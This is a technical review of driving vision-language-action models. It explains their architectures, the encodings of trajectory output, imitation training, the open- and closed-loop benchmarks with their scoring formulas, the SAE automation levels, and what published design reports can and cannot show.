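# Vision-language-action models for end-to-end driving: design, training, language output and evidence of safety

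## What a driving vision-language-action model is and how it is tested

A driving vision-language-action model, or driving VLA, is a large pre-trained network for images and text that engineers have adapted to plan a car's path. Its inputs are images from the car's cameras, usually with the car's speed and a route command such as "left". Its main output is a trajectory, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. Some driving VLAs also write text as they run, such as a reason for braking. Researchers have published dozens of these models since 2023. They disagree about how much the language contributes to the driving, and their tests differ greatly in what they can detect.

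### From a chain of modules to one network

A traditional self-driving system is a chain of separate programs, often called the modular stack. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can build and check each program on its own, so when a car brakes for no reason, they may be able to find the program that reported an obstacle.

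A driving system built from separate modules is weakest where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that the planner then works from a summary that omits some of what the sensors recorded. Errors in early modules also carry through to later ones.

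An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one mapping from sensors to path, trained to optimize the final driving. The network can still have internal structure. UniAD, an influential 2023 model, detects, tracks and forecasts other road users within a single network. Guan and colleagues count it as end-to-end because it trains all of those tasks to support planning.

An end-to-end network with no language component is a vision-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual criticisms of this type, which are that its decisions are opaque, it performs poorly in situations that were rare in training, and it can't take instructions in ordinary language. VLAs are motivated by the hope that a network already trained on huge amounts of text and images will bring general knowledge that driving recordings lack, but this still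 needs evidence.

### The parts of a driving VLA

Hu and colleagues write the general form of a driving VLA as

$$a = H(F(x))$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs, $F$ for the backbone, $H$ for the action head and $a$ for the resulting action.

The inputs $x$ are mostly images, typically from six to eight cameras that together cover the car's surroundings. They also include the car's own state (speed, acceleration, perhaps steering angle) and a route command or a written instruction. Some models also take data from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

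The backbone $F$ is the large pre-trained part. A vision encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, a connecting network converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes everything together. The backbone outputs internal features, which are numbers that people can't read directly.

The action head $H$ turns the features into a driving action $a$. It may be the language model's ordinary word output, or a separate component that calculates, selects or generates a path. The action is usually a trajectory, a list of points $(x_i, y_i)$ at fixed time steps, which a conventional controller tracks. A few models output steering, throttle and brake values directly.

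These models are ego-centric, meaning that they receive the scene from the car they are driving, called the ego vehicle, and plan only that car's path. The coordinates are also relative to that car. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset released for the robotaxi company Waymo, the origin is the centre of the ego vehicle, the first axis points forward and the second points left. A plan with points half a second apart that begins (5, 0), (10, 0), (15, 0.5) therefore means driving at roughly 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, with a slight drift to the left starting in the third step. The dataset's route command is only straight, left or right, so the model has to determine lane changes, speed and how to steer around a parked van.

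Hu and colleagues also apply the name VLA to "dual systems", in which a slow vision-language model advises a separate, faster planner. Arguments about speed apply differently to these systems because the planner can keep driving while the language model is still generating text.

### Tokens and token-by-token generation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary: whole words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation. It writes them one at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, one entry is chosen, and the model runs again with that entry added to its input. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ given the inputs $x$, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

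$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The technical word for this is autoregressive. The steps happen in sequence, so in the standard procedure a reason of 100 tokens takes 100 successive runs of the language model. If the text comes before the trajectory, these runs delay the trajectory, which matters in a moving car.

A model can write its trajectory in the same way, as digits. Guan and colleagues consider this computationally inefficient and awkward for precise control, because a single coordinate may take several tokens. AutoVLA, a 2025 model, instead adds action tokens to its vocabulary. Each one represents a short piece of motion. This shortens the output, but a finite set of pieces can only approximate a smooth curve.

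### Three different things a model may generate

The word "generative" causes confusion in this field because a driving model can generate three different things. The first is a trajectory, which every driving VLA has to produce in some form. The second is text, such as a description, a reason, or an answer to a passenger's question. The third is a prediction of how the scene will look, as future images or 3D geometry. Researchers call a network that makes such predictions a world model. *VGGT-VLA-World* (2026), for instance, describes a system that takes features from a VLA and an action of the ego vehicle and predicts how the surrounding geometry would change.

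A model can have any of these abilities without the others. Guan and colleagues warn that a network that generates realistic video is not necessarily a good planner, and that a persuasive explanation can accompany a weak trajectory. Below, a driving model that "lacks generative output" produces a trajectory but no text.

### Learning by imitation

Nearly all of these models first learn to drive by copying people. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the objective of imitation learning as

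$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is one recorded observation and $y_i$ is what the expert driver did next. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which maps observations to actions, and $\theta$ represents its adjustable parameters. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the expert's action. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss over all $N$ examples small. $L$ is a measure of distance if the model outputs coordinates, and the cross-entropy if it outputs tokens. The cross-entropy is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that matches the expert's path.

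Training a model to match a human driver's recorded path has worked well enough for the field to rely on it for decades, but it has known faults. Several paths may have been fine, but the loss penalizes all except the one the human took. The loss can also miss differences passengers would notice. For example, two plans may be equally far from the human's path while one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason.

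The worst fault is that small errors compound. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has strayed. Once the car drifts a little, the model therefore plans a little worse, and the car drifts further. Yang and colleagues give the example of a slight centring error that grows until the car leaves the road.

### A short history

End-to-end driving dates back to the late 1980s, when ALVINN, a small neural network, mapped images of the road to steering. NVIDIA's PilotNet revived the approach in 2016 with a larger network that learned from human driving and steered a car on real roads. Neither system accounted for the fact that the same view of a junction can call for a left or right turn, depending on the destination. Conditional imitation learning addressed this in 2018 by making the route command an input.

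In the same year, *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced language into driving models as a form of explanation, by attaching a text generator to a driving network. Kim and colleagues trained the generator on 6,984 dashcam videos in which annotators, playing the part of a driving instructor, had written what the driver did and why. They distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the network's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify an action afterwards. They acknowledged that their training texts were often rationalizations, because an observer had written them. Later models that learn to write reasons from an observer's annotations have the same problem.

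In 2023 GPT-Driver and DriveMLM applied large language models to planning itself, and Google DeepMind established the term "vision-language-action" with its robotics model RT-2. In 2024 LMDrive drove in a simulator, following instructions worded like everyday speech. That same year, DriveLM treated driving as a set of linked questions and answers, and DriveVLM described the scene, analysed it and then planned.

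SimLingo, OpenDriveVLA and AutoVLA, all from 2025, connect language and action more closely. Newer systems cited in *Language2Drive* (2026) include DriveMA and Qwen-Drive-1.0. Yao, Kurra and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLGA* that VLAs can describe a scene and still fail to connect their actions to its layout, so they add 3D geometry to vision, language and action.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

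An open-loop test gives the model a recorded scene and scores the trajectory it plans. The plan does not affect the next input, which also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what it receives next. Only a closed-loop test can reveal compounding errors or show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes.

Researchers still use open-loop tests because they are inexpensive, repeatable and built on real camera images. Closed-loop tests are also imperfect, because their results depend on the simulator and on the controller that follows the plan. Guan and colleagues therefore treat good open-loop and closed-loop scores as support for different claims. This seems right, and the same distinction applies to the benchmarks below.

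**nuScenes** is the older open-loop standard. It has 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded by six cameras, according to *CLEAR* (2026). Researchers report the L2 error, which is the average distance in metres between planned and recorded positions, and a collision rate. nuScenes is a weak test of planning. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios are trivial straight driving, and that a "blind" planner, which received the car's own motion but no images, matched the best L2 errors of its time. A low L2 error on nuScenes is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its cameras.

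**NAVSIM** was the proposed remedy. The model plans once from real camera images, a simulator moves the ego vehicle along that plan for four seconds, and everyone else on the road moves as they did in the recording. The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. The terms in the fraction are progress along the route ($EP$), a safe time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). Each lies between 0 and 1. A plan that makes only 80% of the possible progress but scores 1 on everything else gets 11/12, or about 92 on the usual scale of 100. A plan that leaves the drivable area gets 0, whatever its other scores.

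Recorded human drivers score about 95, and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 22. The human score is slightly inflated because the designers removed every scene in which the human's path scored below 80. In the unfiltered data, humans scored 91.

The second version of NAVSIM extends the score. According to the formula in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the new score also multiplies by compliance with driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and another comfort term to the average. This version also has a second stage, with synthetic camera views that depend on what the model did in the first stage. Yang and colleagues class the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop testing with simulation-based scores. That fits better than Hu and colleagues' description of NAVSIM as closed-loop, because the model gets no feedback after its one plan.

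**The Waymo end-to-end dataset** (WOD-E2E) is an open-loop test of rare events, with 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. To show how rare such scenes are, Xu and colleagues ran their selection on 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of those. For scoring, expert raters grade three possible trajectories at a critical moment on a scale from 0 to 10, and the rater feedback score measures how closely the model's plan matches the ones they preferred. More than one plan can therefore score well, including one that goes partly off the road when that is the best move in an emergency. The PDM score would penalize such a plan.

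**Bench2Drive** is a closed-loop test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with computer-generated graphics and traffic that reacts to the car. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) and *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describe it as having 220 routes of about 150 metres, covering 44 kinds of situation. *DriveDPO* (2025) defines the success rate as the share of routes on which the car reaches the destination in time with no traffic violation.

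The driving score is more lenient. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. For CARLA's leaderboard, *LangProp* (2024) lists factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. With the collision alone, it would get 60. Because a model can crash many times and still have a respectable average driving score, the success rate is the number to look at first.

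**Longest6 v2** uses the same simulator and the same kind of driving score on 36 routes of one to two kilometres. *CLEAR* calls it challenging because of the long routes and fast traffic, whereas *PlanT 2.0* notes that it omits the harder situations that CARLA's developers added later. Route length affects the score because penalties multiply. Three collisions with vehicles on one route, for example, leave about 22 points out of 100.

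**AlpaSim**, from NVIDIA, is meant to combine closed-loop driving with realistic images. It uses neural networks to reconstruct recorded scenes, then renders what the cameras would have captured from wherever the model has steered the car. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) entered one track of AlpaSim's 2026 challenge and describe its rules in *Lao Siji*. A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays four metres or more sideways from the route corridor. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering at least 80% of the distance in the recording. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so a car behind does not react if the ego vehicle slows down.

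The challenge ranks entries by a Policy Capability Score. The score is based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a candidate's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question.

Gao and colleagues also show that the same model can score very differently on two tests. They ran AutoVLA with its released weights, without training it in AlpaSim, and it scored 89.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM but 0.185 out of 1 on their set of AlpaSim scenes.

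### Driver assistance and driverless operation

A benchmark score does not show whether a human must watch the road. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the system may steer, control the speed or do both, but a human driver must supervise it the whole time. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must handle its own failures within the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it must do so everywhere. Driverless operation, with nobody responsible for watching or taking over, means Level 4 or 5.

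The levels describe intended roles and do not measure skill. In an example from SAE International, a driver who stops paying attention while a Level 1 system is on still has the role of driver. The same trained network could therefore be used in a Level 2 product in one car and a Level 4 system in another. The two uses need very different evidence, because a Level 4 system has no human to catch its errors, as the driver is expected to do at Level 2.

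### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about driving VLAs comes from several kinds of sources, and none can replace the others. Published designs and training methods show what a developer built, but not how well it drives. Timing measurements show how long the model takes to produce a plan with and without text. Testing whether written reasoning improves driving requires controlled comparisons between models that differ in little else. Intervention tests check whether the text and the planned path are connected by changing one and observing the other. Retraining experiments measure what a trained model loses when its developer adds an ability. Simulators can produce thousands of failures without putting anyone at risk, while public-road records contain real crashes but often too little detail about the software involved. A safety argument for a particular use has to draw on all of this evidence,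 and it is only as strong as the evidence for the claimed level of automation.

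## Published designs: from camera images to a planned path

Published driving VLAs are similar up to the backbone and differ most in the action head. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a model that writes a short reason before it plans, gives enough detail to follow one planning step from the cameras to the wheels.

### One planning step

The step starts with frames from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto for distant objects. NVIDIA's recording cars carry seven cameras, but the experiments used only these two. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An image of 448 by 280 pixels gives 32 × 20 = 640 patches. The encoder then halves the grid in both directions, which leaves 16 × 10 = 160 visual tokens. Each token takes one position in the backbone's input, as a word would.

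Camera images quickly fill the model's input. Seven cameras at 160 tokens each produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment, and a model needs images from several moments to tell a moving car from a parked one. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses three cameras and four frames from each, half a second apart, for a total of twelve images per step. NVIDIA also describes an encoder that merges all the cameras into three fixed grids, one seen from above and two from the side. It produces 288 tokens per moment regardless of the number of cameras, which is about 41 tokens per image with seven cameras. Another encoder also compresses across time and uses up to 20 times fewer tokens than the default.

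Camera images don't show the destination and give only a rough idea of the car's own speed, so the model also receives a history of the car's motion and usually a route command. In NVIDIA's tests, adding route information brought the paths proposed by a small version of Alpamayo-R1 closer to the human driver's. The model proposed six paths per scene, and the closest one was on average 0.955 metres from the human driver's path over six seconds without route information and 0.794 metres with it.

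The backbone processes all of this as one sequence:

$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau\,]$$

Here $o_{\text{image}}$ stands for the visual tokens, $o_{\text{egomotion}}$ for the motion history, Reason for the written reasoning and $\tau$ for the trajectory. Each part depends on everything to its left, so the trajectory can draw on the reasoning but not the other way around. For each token it processes, the backbone stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which the action head uses to produce the trajectory.

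A controller must still convert the planned trajectory into steering and acceleration commands. NVIDIA's simulator tests use a model predictive controller, a conventional program that repeatedly calculates which steering and acceleration would best follow the path over a short horizon. Controllers on real cars typically also smooth the path, so the car's actual motion can differ from the plan.

The car also drives only the beginning of each plan. In Zhou and colleagues' closed-loop test, AutoVLA planned twice a second, so a new plan replaced each five-second trajectory after about half a second.

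### Kinds of action head

Hu and colleagues sort action heads into four kinds. A language head uses the language model's token output, a regression head calculates coordinates directly, a selection head picks from a set of candidate paths, and a generative head turns random noise into a path. Language heads can output ordinary digits or special action tokens, and these two versions behave quite differently.

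A selection head scores each candidate path in a set and outputs the best one, as in WoTE and SeerDrive. If the designers fill the set with paths a car can follow, the output is always drivable. But the head can't output a path that is missing from the set.

### Coordinates written as text

EMMA, a research model from Waymo, needs no separate action head. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini to write the car's future positions as plain text:

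$$O_{\text{trajectory}} = \mathcal{G}(T_{\text{intent}}, T_{\text{ego}}, V)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is Gemini, $T_{\text{intent}}$ is the route command in words, $T_{\text{ego}}$ is a list of the car's recent positions written as text, and $V$ is video from cameras all around the car. The output is a list of coordinates, which another program converts into acceleration and turning. Training this part requires only recordings of where the car went, with no human labels, LiDAR or detailed map.

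Hwang and colleagues chose to write positions as plain text instead of special tokens, accepting that text may take more tokens than a specialized code. With plain text, every task uses the same vocabulary and can reuse as much as possible of what Gemini learned in pre-training. Given the prompt "detect every object in 3D", the same model describes a box around each road user with seven numbers, each to two decimal places, and the object's name. It can also write lanes as strings of points. Training the model on planning, object detection and lane estimation together improved all three.

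Digits are an odd way to represent distance, though, because the cross-entropy loss treats them as unrelated symbols. If the correct tens digit is 1, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to 1. The loss is the same whether the rest of the probability went to 2, an error of 10 metres, or to 9, an error of 80 metres. The format also allows paths that no car could drive, an objection that Zhou and colleagues raise against text waypoints in general.

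Hwang and colleagues list further obstacles to using EMMA on the road. It can't combine camera images with LiDAR or radar, which limits its spatial reasoning. It needs more computation than conventional driving models, and testing it in closed loop requires simulating the sensors, which also takes a lot of computation.

### Action tokens from a codebook

AutoVLA adds 2,048 new entries to the vocabulary of its language model, and each stands for half a second of driving. Zhou and colleagues built this codebook from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded vehicle movements, with a method called k-disk (or k-disc) clustering:

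1. Cut the recorded drives into half-second pieces and note where the outline of the vehicle ends up relative to where it started.
2. Pick pieces one after another, and reject any piece whose final outline is on average within 5 centimetres of one already in the set.
3. Store each of the 2,048 chosen pieces as a movement forward, a movement sideways and a change of heading, $(\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta\theta)$.

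Comparing outlines takes heading into account, because two cars with the same centre point have corners in different places if one is turned a few degrees.

To prepare the training data, the tokenizer replaces each half-second of a human's path with the nearest piece. The model learns to output these pieces as it would words. When it drives, it generates ten, and a decoder joins them in order into a five-second trajectory. Simulated cars move differently from real ones, so Zhou and colleagues built a second codebook for the CARLA simulator.

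*NORD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook of the same size in a 3-billion-parameter model that outputs action tokens and no reasoning text. The pre-trained language model has no vectors for the new codebook entries, so Rawal and colleagues give each entry a random initial vector with the same statistics as the vectors for existing words.

Every piece in the codebook is a movement that a real vehicle made, but a path built from several pieces can still be physically infeasible. Zhou and colleagues' claim that the codebook guarantees feasibility is therefore slightly too strong. Each piece records displacement but not the speed at which the car entered it, so a 2-metre piece can follow a 5-metre one. The average speed would then drop from 10 to 4 metres per second within half a second, a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary brakes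 can manage. The model has to learn from its training data which pieces can feasibly follow one another.

Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of AutoVLA on the same data, one that writes the path as digits in text and one that outputs action tokens. The action-token version scored 80.5 on NAVSIM, compared with 71.3 for the text version. It also reduced the average distance from the human's path from 0.89 to 0.70 metres and the runtime from 7.65 to 3.95 seconds.

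*AutoVLA-D* (2026) reports the opposite. It compares text with nine kinds of action token, which combine three ways of building the codebook with three codebook sizes. Text scored 88.5 on NAVSIM, and the nine token versions scored between 85.3 and 87.8. Each version was trained only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but text scored higher in all nine comparisons.

The two experiments differ in their backbones, camera inputs and training data, and also in how they write the numbers. AutoVLA-D rescales every coordinate before the model sees it:

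$$\tilde{\tau}_t = \frac{\tau_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and the spread of that coordinate at time step $t$ in the training data. A typical position four seconds ahead, perhaps 35 metres away, then becomes a number close to zero, just like a typical position half a second ahead. This probably makes the digits much easier to learn, and it may explain why text did so much better here than in AutoVLA. Neither paper tests that explanation. For now, the claim that language models can't handle precise coordinates looks doubtful.

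AutoVLA-D uses both formats. It first drafts the path in action tokens and then writes the final version as text, which makes the output longer. Before any reinforcement learning, this approach scored nearly 91, compared with 88.5 for text alone.

### One path, encoded twice

A concrete path makes the difference easier to see. Take a car that is travelling at about 8 metres per second and gently speeding up on a nearly straight road. Over the next four seconds, its positions at half-second intervals are:

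(4.02, −0.02), (8.15, −0.05), (12.38, −0.07), (16.73, −0.09), (21.19, −0.11), (25.76, −0.12), (30.44, −0.14), (35.23, −0.15)

If the model writes this as text without the brackets, using one token for each digit, minus sign, decimal point and comma, it needs 93 generation steps: 38 for the forward coordinates, 40 for the sideways coordinates and 15 for the commas. A tokenizer that merges some characters would produce fewer tokens. Rounding to two decimals moves each coordinate by at most half a centimetre, and so each point by at most about 0.7 centimetres. These errors don't accumulate along the path, because every position is measured from the car's starting point.

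With a codebook of half-second pieces, the same path takes eight tokens. Each piece starts where the last one ended, so rounding errors could accumulate. Suppose the first piece ends exactly at (4.02, −0.02) and the nearest entry for the second is 4.1 metres straight ahead. The car would then be at (8.12, −0.02), about 4 centimetres from the true point. The tokenizer in AutoVLA-D chooses the next piece from this rounded position, so the target forward movement becomes 4.26 metres instead of 4.23, which makes up the shortfall. With 1,536 k-disk pieces, this kept the average error on test drives to 3.4 centimetres after one second and 4.1 after four.

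AutoVLA-D uses a third format, in which each half-second of movement takes three tokens, one each for forward movement, sideways movement and change of heading. Each token can take one of 256 evenly spaced values.

| Encoding of the four-second path | Generation steps | Rounding error | Source of the error figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with two decimals | 93 | At most 0.7 cm at each point | Calculation |
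| One token per half-second, 2,048 pieces | 8 | 1.8 cm on average, 2.0 cm at the last point | Zhou and colleagues |
| One token per half-second, 1,536 pieces | 8 | 4.1 cm after four seconds | *AutoVLA-D* |
| Three tokens per half-second, 768 entries in all | 24 | 1.6 cm after four seconds | *AutoVLA-D* |

The error figures come from different drives, so small differences between the rows mean little.

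Small codebooks are much less accurate. Zhou and colleagues found an average error of 6.9 centimetres with 256 entries, which covered only 86% of the movements in the data. With 2,048 entries, coverage rose to 99.4%. Doubling the codebook to 4,096 entries reduced the error to 1.4 centimetres but left almost 9% of the entries unused. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) reports an error of 10.7 centimetres for k-disk with 384 entries. Dividing the same number of entries among four smaller codebooks, with each later one correcting the error left by those before it, reduced this to 0.38 centimetres.

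These rounding errors probably don't matter much. AutoVLA's planned positions were on average 70 centimetres from the human driver's, roughly 40 times its rounding error. When AutoVLA-D doubled its k-disk codebook from 768 to 1,536 entries, its rounding error after four seconds fell from 7.1 to 4.1 centimetres, but its NAVSIM score worsened from 86.9 to 85.9. A larger codebook has more entries that rarely occur in training, which may make the right one harder to predict.

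The number of generation steps is the more important difference. Runtime is not proportional to it, because the model has to process the images whichever output format it uses. AutoVLA's runtime only halved when Zhou and colleagues replaced text with tokens.

### Direct regression

A regression head is a small network that calculates the coordinates from the backbone's features as ordinary decimal numbers, so it needs no vocabulary or codebook and involves almost no rounding. The loss can depend directly on distance, so it is larger for a plan that is 10 metres off than for one that is 10 centimetres off.

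*SimLingo* (2025) describes a model of this type that uses only cameras and combines three tasks: driving in closed loop, answering questions about the scene, and matching its actions to instructions. Hu and colleagues list it among the models with a small head attached to the backbone. The language model's word output gives the answers and the attached head gives the path, so the car can get a path without waiting for the model to generate a sentence.

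The head can also produce all the points of the path at once instead of one by one. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) does this with action queries, which are extra input vectors that serve as placeholders for the trajectory. The queries interact with the backbone's features to produce the path.

The known weakness of regression is averaging. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and half of the human drivers in the training data passed 1.5 metres to its left while the other half passed 1.5 metres to its right. A model that must give a single sideways position $\hat{y}$ and learns from squared error has the expected loss

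$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-1.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}+1.5)^2 = \hat{y}^2 + 2.25$$

This is smallest at $\hat{y}=0$, which takes the car straight into the van. Using the absolute error instead doesn't help, because every value between −1.5 and 1.5 then has the same loss. Action tokens avoid this problem because a model can give 50% probability to a piece that veers left and 50% to one that veers right, then pick one.

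Zhou and colleagues similarly say that simple trajectory decoders may produce impractical paths. However, real scenes are usually less symmetrical than the example, and the route command determines many of the choices. SimLingo had the best results on both Bench2Drive and CARLA's official leaderboard when it came out, so a model can evidently drive well in a simulator despite this weakness.

### From noise to a path

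Generative heads turn random numbers into a trajectory, so one random start can lead to a path left of the van and another to a path right of it. According to Hu and colleagues, this group includes diffusion models, which remove noise in small steps, and variational autoencoders, which decode a path from a random code. Their best-known example among VLAs is ORION, a 2025 model that attaches a generative planner to a vision-language model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the planner makes ORION's paths more feasible, but object to the added complexity and computation.

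Alpamayo-R1 uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Its plan consists of 64 waypoints at 10 per second, which comes to 6.4 seconds, although the paper usually rounds this to six. The model doesn't generate the positions themselves. NVIDIA found that noise in the recorded positions often made training worse, so the model generates two control values for every tenth of a second: the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is how tightly the path bends. A standard set of equations, the unicycle model, then turns the controls into a path:

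$$v^{i+1} = v^i + \Delta T\,a^i$$

$$\theta^{i+1} = \theta^i + \Delta T\,\kappa^i v^i + \tfrac{\Delta T^2}{2}\,\kappa^i a^i$$

$$x^{i+1} = x^i + \Delta T\,\frac{u^i + u^{i+1}}{2}, \qquad u^i = v^i\cos\theta^i$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the heading, $u$ is the component of the velocity along the $x$ axis, and $\Delta T$ is 0.1 seconds. The equation for the sideways position $y$ is the same as the one for $x$, with sine in place of cosine. At a steady 10 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 50 metres (a curvature of 0.02 per metre), the heading changes by 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees per second.

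With this representation, the path can't jump sideways because the car always moves in the direction it is pointing. But the equations don't limit braking to what the tyres can deliver.

The 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures form a list of 128 numbers. To train the head, NVIDIA mixes the human driver's list $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

In this formula $t$ has nothing to do with time on the road. It runs from 0, where the list is pure noise, to 1, where it is the human's plan. The head receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the plan, which is simply $a - \epsilon$. When the car is driving, there is no human plan to mix in. The head starts with pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it predicts:

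$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\,v_\Theta(a_t, o, \text{Reason})$$

where $v_\Theta$ is the predicted direction (not a speed) and $o$ stands for the images and the motion history. After ten steps, the noise has become a plan.

Suppose the right value for a single number is −2 on a normalized scale and the random start is 1. The direction is −2 − 1 = −3. A perfect head would subtract 0.3 at every step, reaching 0.1 after three steps and −2 after ten. In front of the van, two different plans are right, and the first predictions point somewhere between them. As the noise shrinks, the half-finished list comes to resemble one plan more than the other, and the later steps complete that plan.

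A separate, smaller network called the action expert generates the controls. It reads the backbone's key-value cache, including the entries for the written reason. During training, the backbone also learns to output the controls as 128 action tokens, so that text and motion share one vocabulary. On the road, the model does not generate these tokens, because running the small network for ten steps is much faster than running the large one for 128. NVIDIA measured a latency of 99 milliseconds for the complete system in a vehicle.

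### One model or two

All of these designs put the language model in the path from camera to trajectory, so they can't produce a plan until it has run. In a dual system, a separate planner can produce trajectories without waiting for the language model. DriveVLM-Dual, the two-part version of the 2024 model DriveVLM, pairs a slow vision-language model with a conventional planner that runs at its own rate.

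The language model can guide the planner in several ways. Hu and colleagues distinguish explicit guidance, such as a written decision to slow down, from implicit guidance, which consists of internal features that the planner takes as an extra input. Explicit guidance is easier for engineers to inspect. In either case the planner determines the final path, so it can enforce limits on acceleration or distance regardless of the language model's guidance.

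The disadvantage is that the language model's advice can be out of date when it arrives. If the model needs two seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 28 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable for advice such as "roadworks ahead, keep left", but too long if a child runs into the road. In such an emergency the planner has to react without advice, so the system is no better than its planner. Zhou and colleagues also object that using two separate models makes the system more complicated and costly to train. AutoVLA instead uses one network that can either produce action tokens directly or write out its reasoning first.

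The two kinds of design overlap. NVIDIA's newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, plans its own trajectories but can also output short decisions such as "yield" or "change lanes". According to NVIDIA, a separate planner can use these decisions, in which case the model is the slow part of a dual system.

### Sizes, and which models belong in the car

The number of parameters largely determines how much memory a model needs and how fast it runs. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 with backbones of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and larger backbones produced paths closer to the human driver's. AutoVLA and NORD have 3 billion parameters, AutoVLA-D has 4 billion, and some of the models AutoVLA-D is compared with have 8 billion.

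Alpamayo 2 Super, released in 2026, is far larger. It combines a 32-billion-parameter backbone with a 2-billion-parameter action expert and accepts images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* reports that the previous generation had 10 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the 34 billion parameters alone take up 68 gigabytes, compared with about 6 gigabytes for a 3-billion-parameter model.

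NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher model that runs in a data centre, where it can label recordings, evaluate smaller models and provide outputs to train them on. Compact models distilled from it, rather than Alpamayo 2 Super itself, are meant to run in the vehicle on NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor computer. Alpamayo 2 Super's scores therefore don't measure the performance of the models intended for vehicles.

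The extra size has also brought only a modest gain in planning so far. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.911 metres from the path the human drove, against 0.916 metres for the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. In the AlpaSim simulator, the larger model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and the earlier one 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. The larger model was more clearly ahead at answering questions about driving scenes, scoring 79.2 on the LingoQA benchmark against the earlier model's 74.2.

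Models that run in the car commonly have 3 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues chose that size for AutoVLA because they considered it suitable for onboard devices. But they also report that AutoVLA produces only about one plan per second in its fast mode and depends heavily on a powerful graphics processor.

### What a design report can and cannot show

A design report is good evidence of which parts of a model can influence others, but not of how strongly they do. In Alpamayo-R1, the written reason comes before the trajectory and is an input to the action expert, so it can affect the path. NORD produces no written reason that could affect its path. Alpamayo-R1's action expert also receives the images and the motion history, and it could learn to plan from those without using the text. Only an intervention test can show whether it does.

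Design reports are weaker evidence about which choice is better. The groups that publish these comparisons usually favour one of the options, and they change several things at once between papers. AutoVLA and AutoVLA-D reached opposite conclusions about text and action tokens, and a reader of only one paper would have had little reason to doubt it. Outsiders often can't repeat the work. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 80,000 hours of its own recordings. AutoVLA-D's abstract includes an address for the code, but according to a checklist at the end of the paper, the code is not yet public.

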